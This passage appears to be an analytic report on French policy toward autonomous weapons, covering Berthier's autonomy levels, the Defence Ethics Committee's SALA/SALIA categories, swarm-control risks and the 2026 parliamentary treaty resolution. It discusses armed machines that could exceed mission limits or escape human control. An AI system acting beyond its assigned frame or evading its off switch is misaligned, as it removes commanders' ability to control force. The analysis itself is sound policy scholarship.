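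On 13 April 2026, President Zelensky said that Ukrainian forces had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones, for the first time in history. This may not support Berthier's forecast, because De Roucy-Rochegonde and the senators both report the assault without giving the robots' degree of autonomy. If an operator controlled every machine remotely, the assault would be L0 on Berthier's scale. Remote control was common, since the senators mention a Ukrainian plan to buy 25,000 remotely operated ground robots in the first half of 2026.

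The second announcement, on 10 June, is more relevant. The Ukrainian drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that fully autonomous systems had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, during a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. If so, machines at L4 or L5 had already killed people by 2024. That would be an important precedent, but a test is compatible with Ifri's finding that humans normally kept the decision. The claim also comes from a manufacturer, and de Roucy-Rochegonde notes that "combat proven" is a selling point in this market. It is unclear from the claim whether the designers wanted speed, resistance to jamming or simply a trial of the technology.

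Berthier sent the senators a written contribution in 2026. The passages they quote concern the cost and vulnerability of ground robots, not who should decide to fire. He observes that aerial drones and ground robots have been fighting duels near the front for two years. The aerial drone almost always wins, which he attributes to its ability to move in three dimensions rather than to a higher level of automation. He recommends that interceptor drones escort each ground robot.

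Cost matters as well as speed, because a defence that reacts instantly will still lose to a large enough swarm if it runs out of ammunition. Ifri's researchers found that early in the war Ukraine was firing expensive missiles at cheap drones, which it could not sustain, and that it improved its position with mobile gun teams and low-cost interceptors.

The war is only a partial test of the argument, however. De Roucy-Rochegonde considers Russia behind in military AI, so neither army has yet faced an equal opponent that has taken humans out of its decisions. If one side did so and began to win, the other could face much stronger pressure to do the same than either has faced so far.

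### Losing control of a swarm

The reconstructed claim that the slower side loses assumes that the faster side hits the right targets. Berthier gives reason to doubt this when he warns that an enemy who works out a swarm's internal rules can turn them against it, and that a single targeting error can cascade through the whole group. Williams similarly found in the simulation that an enemy could lure the swarm into a trap if no human was in the loop. Human approval takes time, but it gives the swarm a check that does not follow the same rules as the drones.

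Lambert worries that swarms could go wrong even when nobody has deceived them. When many machines interact, small disturbances can amplify each other and produce collective behaviour that no one planned and that harms the attacker as well as the target. Sending a defensive swarm against an attacking one adds to the problem, since each adapts to the other. Lambert fears that such weapons could become unmanageable and stop serving the purposes military and political leaders gave them. De Roucy-Rochegonde describes the same danger between states. One side's system detects a threat and responds, the other's treats the response as a new threat, and the time leaders have to step back shrinks from days to minutes or seconds.

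Lambert thinks this forces a state to choose between renouncing these weapons, which would put its security at risk, and using them, which would risk losing control of them. Lambert would put diplomacy first, with strict international control of research and development. Lambert also accepts robots for purely defensive use if they strictly carry out the intentions of the authorities who deploy them and their freedom of action has fixed limits. The captain's half-hour authorisation would come close to meeting these conditions, as long as the guns behaved as expected.

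Lambert also disputes how much speed matters, quoting the French general Vincent Desportes, who holds that technological superiority affects only the technical and tactical levels of war, while the operational, strategic and political levels decide who wins. A state could then lose engagements to a faster enemy without losing the war, and might accept those losses to keep humans in the loop. This argument is least convincing in the case Berthier chose, because a navy that loses its aircraft carrier in the first engagement may have no time to recover.

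## The Defence Ethics Committee, the ban campaign and Berthier's position

Berthier objects to L5 on military grounds, because he sees hardly any use for it. The Defence Ethics Committee rejects fully autonomous weapons on principle. On 10 January 2020, the day she installed the committee, Parly asked for its opinion. Its 18 members included a former chief of the defence staff, an engineer from the national aerospace research office, and Jeangène Vilmer, who had told the deputies that autonomy is a continuum.

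### Why the Committee refuses SALA

In its opinion of 29 April 2021, the Defence Ethics Committee backed the government's decision to renounce SALA. It argued that such weapons would break the chain of command and conflict with the constitutional principle of *libre disposition de la force armée*, under which France's political authorities must remain free to decide how to use the armed forces.

The Committee saw no assurance that a SALA would respect humanitarian law. It gave the example of a soldier threatened by someone with an adult's build and a child's face. Even soldiers do not resolve that dilemma the same way each time, so programming an answer would be very hard. Its last argument concerned military ethics, which it summed up as honour, dignity, mastery of force and humanity. It expected that letting a machine decide to open fire would cause an identity crisis in the French forces,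 and perhaps a crisis of cohesion.

Better technology could weaken the argument based on humanitarian law, but it would not affect the arguments based on command and constitutional control, because those concern who decides to use force.

The Committee wanted France to refuse to use, make or export SALA, but it called for research to continue. It thought it "not improbable" that a hostile state or a terrorist group would one day use SALA against French troops or civilians, and argued that France had to study autonomy to counter them. It also saw a risk that research might gradually lead to weapons that escape human control, so it asked for ethical and legal checks on the research.

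### What the Committee allows

The Defence Ethics Committee accepts SALIA under conditions. A commander who has assessed the situation may assign the weapon certain critical tasks, which can include identifying, classifying and engaging targets, and remains responsible for the result. For each mission, the chain of command must set the objective, the limits of space and time, and the rules of engagement.

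The weapon may not depart from this frame on its own. Even in an emergency, the chain of command must explicitly approve any new frame, and one SALIA may not give another a mission that exceeds the original. Engineers must also build in safeguards against faults and hijacking, and against commanders who stop assessing the situation or reporting on it. The captain's half-hour authorisation against a drone swarm could satisfy most of these rules.

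On 14 January 2025 the Committee issued a broader opinion on military AI, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. The Committee presents it as a sequel to the 2021 opinion, though none of the new opinion's nine principles or twelve recommendations uses the terms SALA or SALIA. They confirm that human decisions about using AI must follow from a commander's assessment of the situation.

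The Committee's main addition is a recommendation for technology that lets commanders, and the people they delegate to, raise or lower the automation of particular functions, because the acceptable degree of automation varies with circumstances. A commander could then switch a robot from L3 to L4 as a swarm approaches and switch it back afterwards. The Committee also wants soldiers to learn to notice when an AI function has degraded, to take over from it, and to fight without AI.

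### Is an L4 robot a SALA or a SALIA?

An L4 robot chooses its target and fires, but a supervisor can switch it off. The Defence Ethics Committee defines a SALA as a weapon that can both change its own operating rules, especially those for engaging targets, beyond the framework set for it, and use that ability to decide on an action without any assessment of the situation by command. A robot that fires by itself but keeps to fixed rules and limits therefore falls outside the definition. Whether a supervisor can switch the weapon off is not part of the definition.

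The definition of a SALIA supports the same reading, since it includes engagement among the tasks a commander may assign. So does a passage on accidents involving SALIA, where the Committee cites the Phalanx gun as an example of a system that, once in service, detects, classifies and engages threats without human intervention.

The Committee asks whether targeting and opening fire are special functions, and whether commanders may assign them to a SALIA at all, but it gives no general answer and leaves the matter to an ethical and risk analysis. It accepts that people may supervise a weapon's high-level objectives without controlling each attack, provided they have the information to follow the mission, predict what the machine will do and intervene.

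The Committee considers a device that can deactivate the weapon very important, but regards it as only one possible safeguard and recommends it "where appropriate". Other safeguards include a recall command, permanent communication, location tracking and self-destruction if the link fails. The two classifications therefore do not correspond, because the off switch separates L4 from L5 but does not separate SALIA from SALA.

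| A robot that selects targets and fires by itself | Berthier's level | The Committee's category |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps to the limits that command sets, and a supervisor can switch it off | L4 | SALIA, if it has the required safeguards |
| It can extend its own mission beyond those limits, but a supervisor can switch it off | L4 | SALA |
| It keeps to the limits, but nobody can switch it off | L5 | Unclear |
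| It can extend its own mission, and nobody can switch it off | L5 | SALA |

The Committee's definition of a SALA covers a robot that can extend its own mission but has an off switch. The position France took at the CCW in August 2019, which the Committee quotes, excludes such a robot by reserving the term for weapons that use lethal force without any human control or supervision.

The robot that keeps to its limits but that nobody can stop is hard to classify for another reason. It doesn't rewrite its rules, so it is not a SALA by the Committee's definition, but it is hard to reconcile with the requirement that command keep control. A sea mine that explodes when it detects a warship fits neither category, because the Committee considers it a simple mechanism that makes no decisions in the relevant sense.

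The text leaves open how to classify L4 as Berthier describes it, because he does not specify what limits the robot obeys at that level. With limits like those in his anti-submarine example, an L4 weapon would probably count as a SALIA.

The Committee doubts that limits on weapons would always be respected in wartime. It concedes that a weapon that exceeded its limits might occasionally bring an operational advantage, and that a commander might then accept this. It therefore wants technical and organisational guarantees, as well as proper use, to keep weapons within their limits.

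### Where Berthier and the Committee agree and differ

For Berthier, control means deciding and framing a machine's objectives. This is close to the mission frame that the Defence Ethics Committee requires, but he does not specify limits of time and space or demand that command approve every change.

They also agree that the pace of combat and the use of swarms are reasons for more automation. The Committee argues that an army needs to observe, decide and act faster than its opponent, and cites hypersonic missiles and saturation attacks by small armed drones. But it also sees this speed as a danger, because faster action can feed escalation and gradually push people out of decisions. Its rules slow a SALIA only when the mission has to change, so within an approved frame the weapon can fire as fast as its designers allow.

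Berthier and the Committee both warn that an enemy could deceive or hijack armed robots. The Committee adds that hijacking could become easier if no human makes a final check before the weapon fires. This is a reason to prefer L3 to L4, and Berthier does not weigh it against the gain in speed.

Berthier and the Committee reject L5 for different reasons. If jamming became so heavy that off switches rarely worked, and armies began to win battles with robots that nobody could recall, Berthier's objection that L5 has little military value would no longer hold. He also predicts that no commander would accept a machine beyond his control, but commanders could change their minds after a few defeats. The Committee's objection would still hold if the robots could also set their own missions, because France's political and military leaders would have lost control over part of their armed forces. The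 Committee nevertheless recommends reviewing its opinion periodically as technology and military doctrine change.

Berthier takes no position on the Committee's opinion or on a ban in his slides or his 2022 paper. One can infer from his scale that a ban on L5 would remove little that he values, while a ban on L4 would remove weapons he considers useful.

### The case for a ban

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a ban that would cover more than SALA in the French sense. In 2026 the Socialist deputy Pribetich made a similar case to parliament for a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. In *Rapport sur la proposition de résolution européenne (n° 2748)* (2026), he argued that judging whether another person lives or dies is an irreducibly human act. His colleague Laurent Mazaury appealed to human dignity, which he said was not negotiable.

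The campaigners' argument from dignity holds even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, so technical progress cannot refute it. Campaigners are mainly concerned with the people the weapon would kill, whereas the Committee speaks of the dignity of French soldiers. The campaigners' argument is weakest when the target is an uncrewed drone.

Pribetich also argues that autonomous weapons dilute responsibility. To convict someone of a war crime, a court generally has to find intention, negligence or fault in an identifiable person. When software contributes to an attack, the blame may spread among programmers, manufacturers, commanders, operators and politicians. The Committee answers that a weapon is a thing and cannot bear responsibility, and that responsibility stays with the people who authorise its use.

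This answer establishes who should be accountable, but a court might still be unable to convict anyone. If a commander sends out a properly tested robot with lawful orders and it mistakes a farmer's truck for an armoured car, perhaps nobody in the chain has committed a crime. The Committee admits that responsibility would be harder to trace if a Phalanx shot down a friendly or civilian aircraft than if people had decided to fire. SALIA therefore raise the same problem, so a ban on SALA alone would not solve it.

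The third concern is proliferation. Pierre Fossier, scientific director of the French arms company Thales, told Pribetich that building crude SALA requires limited resources. Pribetich concludes that states need common rules before a race develops, while the Committee uses the same danger to justify French research. A state could support common rules and still do research. But if cheap drones and accessible software are enough to build such weapons, it would be hard to keep them from armed groups by treaty, since these groups do not sign treaties.

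### The objections to a treaty

French officials have long objected that states do not agree on what an autonomous weapon is. Yann Hwang, France's former representative in the CCW's expert group, told Pribetich that technical definitions had blocked the negotiations. Pribetich would avoid the problem by asking how much control people have, whatever the technology. He wants that control to be real and attributable to an identifiable person.

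Berthier considers the line between SALA and SALIA too formal. He thinks states could build weapons that stay just inside the permitted category, then switch them to greater autonomy once a war begins. He compares these states, with reservations, to those that stay close to a nuclear weapon without building one. But his own test faces the same difficulty. A robot that waits for approval during an inspection could later be set to fire without it, and inspectors would struggle to detect this in advance.

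The other main objection is that a treaty would achieve little without the leading military powers. In 2026 Constance Le Grip and other deputies, mostly from Emmanuel Macron's camp, argued that a treaty binds only the states that join it. They feared that a separate conference of like-minded states would scatter diplomatic efforts and weaken the talks at the CCW. Their colleague Vincent Ledoux later warned of a strategic asymmetry if only states already convinced accepted the rules.

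Pribetich replies that a treaty with enough members also influences states outside it, through industry, military doctrine and diplomacy. He cites the international ban on anti-personnel mines, which has reduced their use, though he acknowledges abuses. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because inspectors can find and count mines more easily than they can check how a drone's software chooses targets.

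Aurélien Saintoul, a deputy of La France insoumise, went further. He wanted a frank debate on whether states that refused the rules would really win every war, and he called France hypocritical for insisting on the CCW when it knew that Russia was blocking progress there. His complaint about the forum is hard to dismiss, because the convention's 126 member states work by consensus and any one of them can stop a treaty. Discussions since 2013 have not led to formal negotiations. A treaty made elsewhere could move faster, but it would probably leave out the states whose weapons matter most to Berthier's argument about tempo.

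### The draft resolution of 2026

The French government was unenthusiastic about a treaty when Parly was minister, but it voted for the 2024 UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Pribetich lists France among the countries that have supported the idea of a binding instrument. By 2026, deputies were arguing mainly about which weapons a treaty should cover and where states should negotiate it.

The Socialist group tabled a resolution in favour of a treaty on 5 May 2026, and the National Assembly's European affairs committee adopted an amended version on 17 June. The original text used a definition from the CCW's expert group that covers weapons able to select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Le Grip and her colleagues added an exception for SALIA because, they explained, the definition could otherwise cover semi-autonomous systems that French forces already use or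 are developing, such as missile defences.

The deputies rejected another of Le Grip's amendments, which would have replaced "effective" human control with "appropriate" control. Under her wording, the degree and timing of control would have varied with the weapon and the mission, and stricter control beforehand would have justified more autonomy afterwards. Pribetich objected that people must understand the system and have the time and power to stop it.

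The amended text calls for effective human control over every decision to use lethal force, but exempts SALIA, which by the Committee's definition can include weapons that engage targets by themselves. Pribetich seems to have understood SALIA more narrowly when he accepted the exception. He described them as weapons that leave the final decision to engage to a human, which the Committee's definition does not require, and gave a guided missile as an example.

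Le Grip also wanted the resolution to say that regulation should cover the uses of military AI and not research. She cited the Committee's 2025 opinion, but the principle she relied on asks only that researchers be able to work responsibly and consider the ethics of their results, not that they be exempt from regulation. Pribetich, a former researcher, answered that teams told to develop autonomous weapons would end up producing killer robots, and the deputies rejected the amendment.

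Another challenge to the exception, *Amendement n° AE9* (Lecoq, 2026), proposed deleting it because the distinction between SALA and SALIA was confusing and did not appear in the CCW negotiators' draft of 5 June 2026. Nobody moved the amendment, so the foreign affairs committee never voted on it. The committee did adopt Pribetich's *Amendement n° AE20*, which limited the resolution's title to lethal weapons.

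The foreign affairs committee took up the resolution on 15 July. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026) records that the far-right National Rally supported the resolution but regretted that a European doctrine would dilute France's position. Pribetich told his colleagues that the resolution would show the government what parliament wanted without binding its negotiators. States were to decide whether to renew the expert group's mandate at the CCW's review conference, scheduled for November 2026. In July, Pribetich said that the signals from the talks were fairly positive but that the talks might still fail.

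### Pendragon as a test

France plans to have a robotic combat unit called Pendragon by around 2027, according to Theatrum Belli. The unit could show how the French distinction between SALA and SALIA works in practice. If a person approves every shot, its robots will be at L3 or below and will raise no dispute about SALA. If some are allowed to fire by themselves, the ministry will need to show who sets the limits of each mission and what prevents the robots from exceeding them, because calling them SALIA will not be enough to meet the Committee's conditions.

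A robot that keeps firing after jamming cuts its link is temporarily at L5, but the Committee might still accept it as a SALIA if it stayed within its assigned area and time.

Groups of robots could break the Committee's rule on passing on missions even if every machine had a working off switch. This would happen if a leading robot sent others to attack outside the area their commander had approved. The ministry could address much of this by publishing the limits and safeguards it intends to use. In June 2026, the deputies on the European affairs committee similarly called for France to publicly clarify its position on autonomy in lethal weapons.
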